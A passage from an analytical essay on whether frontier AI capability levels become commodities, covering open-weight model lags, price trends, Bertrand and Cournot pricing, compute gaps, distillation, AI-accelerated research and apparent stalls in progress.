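Some older studies found even longer lags. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites one from 2024 that found open-weight models were a year behind. The study's date must partly explain the longer lag, since open-weight developers had just taken 16 months to match GPT-4 and DeepSeek had not yet released R1. But Epoch AI's three-month average also covers 2023 and 2024, so Epoch's generous rule for what counts as a match probably explains much of the difference.

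The average lags could also be too short because of the tests used to measure them. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. It adds that the private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions.

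A lag can be measured only for levels that someone has already matched. In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60. Open-weight developers therefore took 3.4 months to reach 51, but this doesn't show how long they will take to reach 60.

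AISI estimates that the lag in hacking ability is four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older.

AISI warns that these results don't support conclusions about other abilities. It also warns that although open-weight models kept up with rapid progress until February 2026, this does not predict whether they will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made afterwards. This second warning is a level-relative objection from the people who collected the evidence. But AISI names no cause that would make the later jumps harder to copy, so the warning makes the estimated lag of four to seven months less certain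 without giving a reason to expect a longer one.

The estimates differ on whether the lag is growing. AISI found that it had shrunk, Epoch AI's average rose by a month, and *How far behind are open models?* concludes that the gap was smallest when R1 came out and has grown since. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones, have been between four and 14 months behind American models since 2023. The lag varies so much that a few releases can create or reverse a trend.

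*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), a half-joking forecast by the AI vendor Doubleword, fits a line to open models' lag on one index and extends it until the lag reaches zero in early December. Doubleword then repeats this on 18 benchmarks, because a single one doesn't give a complete picture. In mid-October, Epoch AI still found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to compare smooth lines fitted to the scores of Chinese and US models. This makes the estimate less sensitive to single releases, but scaling01 admits that it can also hide a real break in the trend.

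### The price of a level and the price of the best model

If levels of AI capability become commodities, their prices should fall. The price of reaching a fixed level has fallen, but the cost of running the best model has risen.

Gundlach and colleagues measured both. They multiplied the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the price of a token at the time, which gave the cost of running the whole test. They then fitted the equation

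$$\log(\text{cost})=\beta_0+\beta_1\log\!\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)+\beta_2\,t$$

where s is the model's score, as a share of the maximum, and t is the date in years. The term β₁ allows for better models costing more. That leaves β₂ to show how the cost changes over time among models with the same score. If β₂ is −2.3, for example, the cost falls to a tenth each year.

Between April 2024 and November 2025, among models that offered the best value when they came out, the cost of a given score on tests of science questions and competition mathematics fell by a factor of five to ten a year. The estimate for coding was similar but much less certain, because it was based on only 19 models. Some earlier studies had found falls of up to 1,000-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues think those estimates are higher partly because they used the price per token, and recent models use many more tokens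 to answer the same question.

Competition explains only part of this fall. Open-weight models should already sell for little more than they cost to run, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the fall in those models' prices as mainly technical. They attribute the slightly faster fall in closed models' prices to shrinking profit margins. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they estimate that better methods alone cut costs about threefold a year, more than either hardware or competition did.

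They also found that prices fell faster at higher levels. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. This is some evidence that higher levels get cheaper at least as quickly as lower ones, although the first models to reach a high score are often expensive, so the price has further to fall.

Over the same period, the cost of running the frontier models rose by a factor of three to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. Suppose the best model costs $100 to run on some test today. By these estimates, getting the same score in a year would cost between $10 and $20, but running the new best model would cost between $300 and $1,800. AI would then be getting cheaper at a fixed level of capability but more expensive at the frontier. The rising cost may only mean that the best models need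 more computing, so it doesn't prove that the labs have pricing power.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tries to estimate how the quality-adjusted price of a completed task has changed. It multiplies each model's listed price by the number of tokens it produces on a fixed set of tests. The main estimate is an annual change of +0.31 since April 2025, with an uncertainty range of −0.61 to +1.45, so prices could have been falling, flat or rising. None of the paper's 12 estimates of this kind rules out zero change, and it concludes that its data are insufficient to answer the question.

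The main difficulty is that the paper takes all its token counts from July or August 2026 and applies them to every earlier month, so it can't detect whether a model has come to use more or fewer tokens. It is therefore not evidence that AI has stopped getting cheaper. The paper itself cites Emberson and Roodman's estimate that the lowest price of reaching a given level has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. Its own prices cover only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest way to reach some level in Emberson and Roodman's data between April 2025 and July 2026.

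### The price war of 2026

By mid-2026, some commentators thought the frontier itself was becoming a commodity. DeLong's *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* quotes Kedrosky's finding that the best model's lead over the 90th-percentile model had fallen from 26% to 6%. These percentages are misleading because Epoch AI could have started the ECI scale anywhere. With the best model at about 159, a 6% lead is nine points. If Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, the same nine-point lead would be 18%.

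The lead also seems to have shrunk in points, but nine points is still slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If five points still correspond to about a doubling of METR's time horizon, a model with a nine-point lead would be able to do tasks more than three times as long, and a customer with long tasks would not treat the two models as interchangeable.

DeLong's historical argument seems stronger. In the summer of 2023 OpenAI had the best model and far more users than anyone else. If learning from those users could have kept it improving faster than its competitors, it should have pulled further ahead. It did not, so one plausible reason to expect the next level to stay exclusive has already proved wrong once.

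In June 2026 Semafor reported that AI was facing its first price war. Anthropic's Fable cost roughly 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4, and some customers had cut their bills up to 95% by using expensive models only for complex tasks. In July, SpaceX released Grok 4.5 at less than half the price of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and Big Technology suggested there might eventually be six or more frontier developers instead of two or three.

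The price cuts continued in September. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna halved costs for the company's top business customers compared with earlier versions, and that Anthropic said Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. xAI had promoted Grok 4.7 on price, but the model lost much of that advantage within 24 hours.

Fable's price is consistent with the Bertrand argument. Fable could do things that V4 could not, so Anthropic was selling at a level with few or no other suppliers, where the theory allows a premium. This fits Kyars's view that only the newest level earns a premium. Interconnects describes a similar market, in which open-weight models make each task much cheaper once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

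Prices for models at the same level are a better test. AISI compared what pairs of models cost on tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that three new open-weight models were comparable in intelligence to the leading closed ones at between a sixth and a half of the price. If these products were interchangeable, no company could charge 45 times as much as a competitor and keep its customers. That gap would count against commoditisation if customers see differences that the tests miss, but not if few of them still buy Opus 4.5 now that Anthropic sells newer models.

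Customers have at least begun to buy cheaper models. Tunguz (2026), in *A Change in AI Strategy*, uses data from the business-spending company Ramp to argue that models have just become commodities. He is a venture capitalist, so he has a financial interest in the question. Token use rose by 50% from July while prices fell by 41%, and frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% in August to the mid-40s. The first two figures imply that spending on tokens fell by about 11%, since 1.5 × 0.59 is 0.885. Mills, however, cites a Citadel Securities report that overall AI spending is increasing. If Ramp's price figure is an average over everything customers buy, part of the fall may come from customers moving to smaller models. Even in Ramp's data, frontier models still account for close to half of the tokens used.

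At the end of October, Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) seemed to show a reversal. Village, which sells data tools, identified the most capable model available at each of 201 budgets, ranging from 1% to 300% of GPT-5's cost per task. An open-weight model was the most capable at 41% of these budgets in June, but at only 3% by 31 October. Village credits most of the change to two cheap OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra.

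This vendor's analysis relies on Village's own estimates of capability and cost, and the result depends partly on the range of budgets. Widening the range to between 0.3% and ten times GPT-5's cost raises the October figure from 3% to 16%. The share has also swung before, usually because of a single release; it went from 7% in mid-2025 to 52% three months later. A model wins a budget even if it is only slightly better than the next one, so a low share doesn't show that open-weight models are poor substitutes.

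Models can become commodities without closed models losing to open-weight ones. Closed labs that keep undercutting open-weight developers are doing what the Bertrand argument predicts. OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 families account for 11 of the 21 models and settings that offer the best value at some price, which is harder to reconcile with that argument. If one company kept that position for long, customers would have fewer equally good alternatives than Narayanan and Kapur assume.

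Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose steeply up to November 2025, but it may no longer be rising. On 18 November, Artificial Analysis reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon was slightly more capable than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, and cost about 17% less per task. Opus 5.5 is also cheaper to run than the model before it. But Neon and Opus 5.5 are both updates within a generation, and a model at a new level could still be much more expensive.

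## What could stop a more capable level from becoming a commodity?

Rivals matched GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5 in turn, so anyone who expects a later level to stay scarce needs to identify a cause that gets stronger as models improve. That cause could delay rivals further, leaving only one or two sellers of the new level for longer, or let those sellers charge more until rivals catch up.

### Computing power

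A lab with more computing power, or compute, can run more experiments, train larger models and serve more users. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. OpenAI spent even more.

A lab with a tenth of a rival's compute could still compete if it used that compute ten times as efficiently. But as Epoch AI points out, whatever makes the lab more efficient has to help it more than it helps the rival. If a new method halves everyone's training costs, the rival keeps its tenfold advantage.

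A poorer lab might invent better methods, because a shortage of compute pushes it to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it. A failed attempt wastes far more compute at a lab whose training runs are many times larger. Epoch AI doubts that this is enough, because testing ideas also takes compute and some inventions save more at larger scale, both of which favour richer labs. Richer labs also pay more. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

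A lab that is behind could also copy other people's methods. Academics built a rough equivalent of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic rebuilt the method behind o1 in about two weeks. But a lab that knows the method still has to train a model with it, which might take three months, and the leader makes further progress in the meantime. Richer labs can also copy poorer ones, especially when the poorer ones publish their models.

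Copying a model's answers seems to help more. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". (Strictly, the term means training on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible output, but people now use it for both.) DeepSeek used R1 as the teacher and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as students, and needed only about 800,000 examples, or four billion tokens. The table gives the scores Epoch AI reports. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

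| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

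The smallest student has about a 25th of R1's active parameters but still scores 84% on MATH. On GPQA, which has four options per question, it scores 34%, when guessing would get about 25%. Depending on which test you looked at, you would think the student had nearly caught up with R1 or had learned very little. The compute savings also depend on the test. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score by multiple orders of magnitude.

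Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but doesn't close it. If distillation made a poorer lab's compute go four times as far, a tenfold gap would act like a 2.5-fold gap, and a thirtyfold gap like a 7.5-fold one. Compute would therefore make a later level scarcer than earlier ones only if the gap widened or distillation became less effective. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall gap hasn't changed much over time, which would explain why Chinese models haven't fallen much further behind.

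The compute gap may well widen soon. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit the chips that China can buy. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Washington announced further limits on 16 November 2026. Chinese labs could respond by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or making their own. Epoch AI thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run. If a lack of compute is holding rivals back, they should fall further behind as the compute gap widens, most visibly on private tests.

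Even then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all be on the same side of the gap. On the Bertrand argument, two sellers are enough to bring prices down, so a shortage of chips could shut out every open-weight developer without giving anyone a monopoly. A monopoly would require a gap among the richest labs too.

### Withheld models

Rivals need access to a model to distil it, and Epoch AI notes that leading labs could keep their most powerful models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers. Labs could easily become more restrictive as capability grows, since they have more reason to limit access to a model that could do more harm.

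Some of its rivals do seem to rely on distillation. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax alone may have gathered 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as many as it took to distil R1. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI stated in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and significantly shortens the time they need to develop a model.

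Anthropic and the American government have reasons to present Chinese labs as dependent on American ones, and Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried by The Straits Times, is more independent. It found distillation in mainstream industrial use. The report also says that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. The practice isn't limited to Chinese labs. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a claim that Thinking Machines, an American lab, used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

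Withholding a model is difficult because labs make money by letting people use it, and every customer receives its outputs. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, so blocking suspicious accounts won't stop them. Labs could instead make the outputs less useful. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the security agencies' recommendations, which include limiting how deeply a model reasons for suspected copiers, or moving them to a weaker model without telling them. This works only if a lab can tell who the copiers are, because doing it to everyone would make the product worse.

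A lab that serves only a few customers also gives up most of the market, so a capability level it withholds from everyone else could be scarce but not very profitable. Caution may also shorten the lab's lead. According to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic has told investors that its safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors that don't have them. And a rival with enough compute to train its own frontier model doesn't need to distil anyone else's.

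If withholding works, rivals should take unusually long to match a restricted model, then catch up quickly once it goes on general sale. A long lag alone wouldn't show that withholding works, because labs are likely to restrict their most capable models, which are presumably harder to match anyway.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Labs that fell behind have been able to catch up by copying ideas and distilling rivals' models, which has made leads hard to keep. People who expect lasting leads think this is starting to change, because labs now use their own models to help build the next ones. The lab with the best model would then also have the best help building the next one, and might pull further ahead with every release.

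A toy equation shows what they disagree about with those who expect rivals to keep catching up. Let D be the capability gap between the leader and a rival. Let a be the rate at which the leader's advantage adds to itself, and c the rate at which copying closes the gap. Then

$$\frac{dD}{dt}=(a-c)\,D$$

If c is larger than a, the gap shrinks towards zero. If a is larger, the gap grows, and it grows faster the wider it gets. If a − c were 0.7 a year, for example, the gap would double about once a year. Rivals' success in matching earlier levels suggests that copying was strong enough to close the gap then. But it is weak evidence about a level at which AI systems do most of the research, because a was probably close to zero at every earlier level.

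We have some evidence about how large a is now. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in early 2026 that coding models were speeding up work by 15% to 20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a lab that worked 20% faster than rivals without AI help would gain roughly three points on them each year. But rivals also get help, from their own models or from the leader's. Epoch AI judged in April that the gains from AI help were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years.

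Anthropic is betting on AI systems that improve themselves. In October 2026 it published its prospectus, the document a firm must file before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, summarises the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning building such systems, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its growing use of AI in research may make its models advance faster than its safety measures. These statements show that Anthropic takes self-improvement seriously, but a company that fears losing to its rivals can't be far ahead of them. If three labs close the loop within a few months of each other, customers will be able to buy the next level from any of the three.

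Faster research would widen the gap mainly if the leader sped up more than the others, because a speed-up that all labs share has little effect on it. Suppose everyone's research goes twice as fast. A rival that stayed six months behind would be 14 points behind instead of seven. But it should need only three months to do the work that used to take six, which brings the gap back to seven.

Narayanan and Kapur think a sudden jump of this kind is highly implausible, but they leave their argument to a longer paper. In the essay, they say that many policymakers and investors aren't comfortable betting on such a jump and have to plan for a world without one. That is sensible advice, but it isn't evidence about how likely the jump is. Their better evidence is that the labs have adopted each major approach to building models at nearly the same time as one another, which suggests that copying is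 fast. Copying might slow down if AI systems took over the research, because ideas now spread partly through human researchers gossiping and changing employers.

The clearest sign of a runaway lead would be one lab pulling further ahead of the second-best lab over several releases, without a matching increase in its share of compute. Faster progress across the frontier as a whole wouldn't be enough to show a runaway lead.

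### A few sellers with different products

Even if several labs reach a new level, competition might not push its price down to cost. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked Amodei how AI labs would ever make a profit. Amodei replied that the industry would have few firms, and that such industries tend towards a Cournot equilibrium, in which margins are modest but not zero.

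The name comes from the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. In Bertrand's model, firms choose prices and can serve every customer who turns up. In Cournot's, each firm chooses how much to supply, and the price then settles at the level where buyers take all of it. If the price falls by one unit for each extra unit on sale, the textbook result is

$$p=c+\frac{A-c}{n+1}$$

Here c is the cost of serving one more unit, n is the number of firms, and A is the price at which nobody would buy. A monopolist's mark-up is half of A − c. With three firms it is a quarter, and with ten an eleventh. Cournot's model suits AI labs better than Bertrand's to the extent that they have to order data centres years in advance and can run out of capacity.

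Amodei illustrated a lab's finances with made-up numbers. A lab pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half of it serves customers and brings in $150 billion, and the other half goes to research, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. In general, if r is the share of compute that goes to research, and each dollar spent on serving customers brings in m dollars, the lab makes a profit when

$$r<1-\frac{1}{m}$$

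The right-hand side is the gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to serve customers. In Amodei's example it is two-thirds, which is above the half that goes to research. If competition drove prices down to cost, m would be 1 and the margin would be zero.

Amodei used other numbers to explain why labs were losing money at the time. In his example, a model cost $1 billion to train last year, and this year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, for an overall profit of $2 billion. But the lab is also spending $10 billion this year to train the next model, so it loses $7 billion for the year. He expects such losses to end when training budgets stop multiplying.

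His example seems plausible given Anthropic's real figures. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion and computing costs of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. That is $1.82 of revenue for each dollar spent on compute, compared with $1.50 in the example. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $693 million, because a lab has other costs that the example leaves out. Mowshowitz gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter.

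Customers are therefore paying well above the cost of serving them, as Cournot's model predicts. Narayanan and Kapur would attribute this to a temporary shortage of capacity. By Yeni Safak's count, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers since late 2025, which it owes regardless of demand. If the labs have ordered too much capacity, they will have a strong reason to cut prices to fill it. Amodei himself said that a lab makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates it.

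In the Cournot argument, capability matters only through n, the number of firms that can afford to reach a level. Amodei compared AI with cloud computing, which has three or four large providers because entry takes so much money and skill. A newcomer with $100 billion to invest would mostly reduce everyone's profits, including its own. If each level costs more to reach than the last, higher levels should have fewer sellers. Going from six firms to three would raise the mark-up from a seventh of A − c to a quarter.

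The comparison with cloud computing may be less helpful than it looks. Narayanan and Kapur attribute the cloud companies' margins to lock-in, such as fees for moving data elsewhere and contracts that commit customers to a level of spending. Anthropic has less of this protection. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) reports that 83% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 depended on how much customers used its models. Amodei argues that models differ from one another more than cloud services do, and that Claude and GPT, for instance, are good at different types of coding. But according to Yeni Safak, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the differences between advanced models may narrow.

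Patel's more basic objection was that a lab's margin depends on how good the alternatives are. He said a lab that stopped training new models would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. If so, Amodei's equilibrium would need progress to continue forever. Amodei denied this and said high entry costs keep the number of firms small whether or not progress continues.

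Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are at most six months old. We would expect this if Patel is right. But customers may switch to a new model just because it is available, and might otherwise have kept paying for the old one. To settle the disagreement, we would need a period when progress has slowed, capacity has caught up with demand and several firms sell models at the same level. If those firms still charged well above cost, Amodei would be right.

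Amodei also has a large financial interest in the answer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists him as chief executive and co-founder. The company is about to sell shares to the public, and those shares are worth far more if margins last. Investors in companies that build applications on models have the opposite interest, because cheap models raise those companies' profits. These interests are a reason to trust both groups' figures more than their forecasts. Even the warnings in a prospectus are weaker evidence than they seem, because companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of.

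### What a better model is worth

Sellers at a higher level could also earn more if customers valued it more. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, writes that when intelligence rises in equal steps, its value to society rises faster than exponentially. He also writes that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step multiplies the resources needed by the same factor.

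Suppose each level costs ten times as much as the one before, so four successive levels cost 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. If value also rose tenfold each time, the return on investment would never change. If value grows faster than exponentially, the multiple itself keeps growing. With multiples of 10, 20 and 40, the four levels would be worth 1, 10, 200 and 8,000, and the return on the fourth would be eight times the return on the first. This is why Altman sees no reason for investment to stop growing in the near future. However, he gives no data to show that value grows this fast. The claim is also hard to test, because intelligence has no natural unit and how steeply value rises depends partly on how we space the levels.

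The claim is also about the value a model creates, not the share a lab can capture. According to the Bertrand argument, a lab alone at the top level in this example could charge up to 7,800 more than the price of the level below until an equal rival appeared. The model would be worth 8,000 to customers with or without that rival.

Short leads become more lucrative as value rises. A lab alone at the third level could have charged at most an extra 190, so a lead of the same length would be worth about 41 times as much one level up. But Altman's claim doesn't imply that the lead would last longer, and the extra money might shorten it by attracting more rivals.

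Altman doesn't claim that the labs will keep the gains. In the same essay he says that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. He suggests that AI may turn out like the transistor, whose benefits have spread everywhere even though most people never think about the companies that make it. Narayanan and Kapur also expect AI to create enormous value, but show how little of it might reach the labs. If investors put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure and the industry earned a net margin of 5%, it would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year to recover the money in five years. The higher figure is about a quarter of world GDP.

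If customers value higher levels more, the premium they pay for the newest level over the one below should grow with each level. They do pay a premium now. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text in August, but Yeni Safak reports that Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Anthropic's customers were therefore paying at least 1.8 times as much for a given amount of text as everyone else on the platform. But this is one platform at one time, and evidence for Altman's claim would have to cover several levels.

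### When models can build models

Building a frontier model takes a great deal of expertise as well as capital, which helps keep newcomers out. Amodei conceded, against his own forecast, that if AI systems could build models themselves, that ability might spread throughout the economy. He told Patel that this would be an argument for "commoditizing the whole economy at once" rather than AI models in particular, since nobody in any industry would have much protection from competitors. He expects this to happen only long after AI reaches what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center".

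Patel suggested that the AI industry might be unusually exposed to commoditization, because AI research depends heavily on raw intellectual ability, which would by then be abundant, and because few technologies today spread as quickly as new AI methods. Amodei replied that AI research involves more than coding and that parts of it aren't moving fast, but that the whole economy would eventually move at the same pace.

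The ability that might give one lab a runaway lead could therefore also help its rivals catch up, depending largely on who gets to use it. A lab that kept such a model for its own research would speed up only its own work. If it sold access, rivals could use the model to do research too, and a lab short of talent would gain more than one that already had plenty. Rivals would still need chips to train their own models, so differences in compute could matter even more than they do now.

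## When progress seems to stall, what does that show about later models?

A lasting stall in AI progress would give rivals time to catch up with the leading labs. Since late 2024, people have claimed several times that one had begun, pointing to flat scores, disappointing new models or a weak economic effect. Any of these can happen for reasons unrelated to what the next model will be able to do.

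### Tests that run out of room

A ceiling effect occurs when a test stops registering improvement because models already do nearly as well on it as is possible. We can see how this works with Epoch AI's formula, in which a score depends on the gap between a model's capability and the test's difficulty. Take two invented tests, an easy one with a difficulty of 130 and a hard one with a difficulty of 160, both with a slope of 0.2. Four models, each ten points more capable than the last, would get these scores:

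| Model's capability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 140 | 88% | 2% |
| 150 | 98% | 12% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 50% |

The models improve at a constant rate, but their gains on the easy test shrink from 38 percentage points to 10 and then to less than 2. On the hard test, the gains grow from less than 2 points to 10 and then to 38. Someone who had only the easy test would report that progress had stalled, but with only the hard test they might report explosive progress.

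Near the top of a test, it helps to count errors instead. On the easy test, the share of wrong answers falls from 12% to 1.8% and then to 0.25%, or about sevenfold each time, which doesn't look like a stall at all. This stops working if some questions are faulty, because then even a perfect model gets them "wrong". Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with this problem on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning tasks. It rescales each raw score as

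$$p=\frac{p_{\text{raw}}-g}{m-g}$$

where g is the score that guessing would get and m is the highest score possible (anything below g counts as zero). If g is 25% and m is 90%, a model with a raw score of 87% seems to have 13 points left to gain. It has really covered 95% of the distance and has three points left.

The same thing happens at the bottom of a test. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that successive GPT models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 would make a mostly flat line. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require the solver to work out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize, which runs the test, later scored GPT-5 at 9.9% in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 at 52.9% that December. The flat line was accurate, but the first two models in the table would also produce a flat line on the hard test.

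ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, followed the same course. The best score at its release in March 2026 was 0.5%. ARC Prize measured 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with extra software that OpenAI designed to manage the model's working memory, so these scores partly depend on the tools around a model.

Sudden rises in scores can also mislead. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that when researchers notice a test is within reach of current methods, they focus heavily on it. A steep rise on one test may therefore reflect a few months of concentrated effort more than a general gain in ability. To tell a test's ceiling from a real stall, or a targeted gain from a broad one, we need several tests of different difficulty, preferably including some that nobody has trained for.

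### The "wall" of 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents. The progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had come mostly from scaling up this stage, so many commentators concluded that AI had stopped improving much.

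OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, at 30 times the price of GPT-4o per input token. *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports that the model scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, up from 9.3% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small and much cheaper reasoning model, scored 87.3%. More pretraining had clearly helped, though far less than training a model to reason at length.

Scores on the ECI followed a similar pattern. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of June 2024, scored 130. The gain was four points in 15 months, although GPT-4's score is uncertain enough that the true gain could have been much larger or even zero. Over the next six months, during which the reports of a wall appeared, the top score rose by almost 13 points, to o1's 142.8.

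Epoch AI examined the change more carefully in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to some point and checked how well each predicted the following months. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a definite date. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The split may not reflect reasoning alone, because labs also began to use more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and more computing power per answer at about the same time. Several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure.

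The slowdown of 2024 was probably real, but it was specific to pretraining. AI could still reach o1's level, though getting there by pretraining alone would have been very expensive. The record of earlier GPT models was a reasonable guide to the next model built the same way, as GPT-4.5 more or less confirmed, but a poor guide to a model built differently, such as o1.

Someone who raised the level-relative objection in November 2024 could have supplied the premise that people usually leave out. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 two months earlier, so they could point to a new method that was already in use and had public scores. That is a much stronger argument than saying that somebody will surely find a new method.

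Even the slowdown in pretraining may not have lasted. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that pretraining was still giving Anthropic gains, and that reinforcement learning now showed the same steady pattern across a wide variety of tasks. Anthropic sells the resulting models, so he has a commercial interest in this claim.

New methods don't always arrive so promptly. Programs that transcribe telephone conversations made little progress for roughly a decade after 2000, while researchers refined one family of statistical models. Then *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reported that using a neural network for one part of the system cut the error rate on a standard test from 27.4% to 18.5%. The method's limits had caused this plateau too, but anyone who predicted in 2001 that a better method would soon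 end it would have been wrong for ten years. A plateau caused by a method's limits doesn't mark a limit on capability, but we can't guess how long it will last without knowing whether an alternative exists.

### The disappointment over GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after raising very high expectations. The Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, treated the model as proof that making models bigger had failed to produce general intelligence. Some officials in Washington seem to have drawn similar conclusions.

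People expected GPT-5 to be a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It scored 24 points above GPT-4 on the ECI, about as large a gain as anyone could have hoped for. But OpenAI had released o1 and o3 in between, and GPT-5 was only seven points above o1. More frequent releases make each step smaller. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year and a new best model comes out every two months, the average step is just over two points, which few users will notice.

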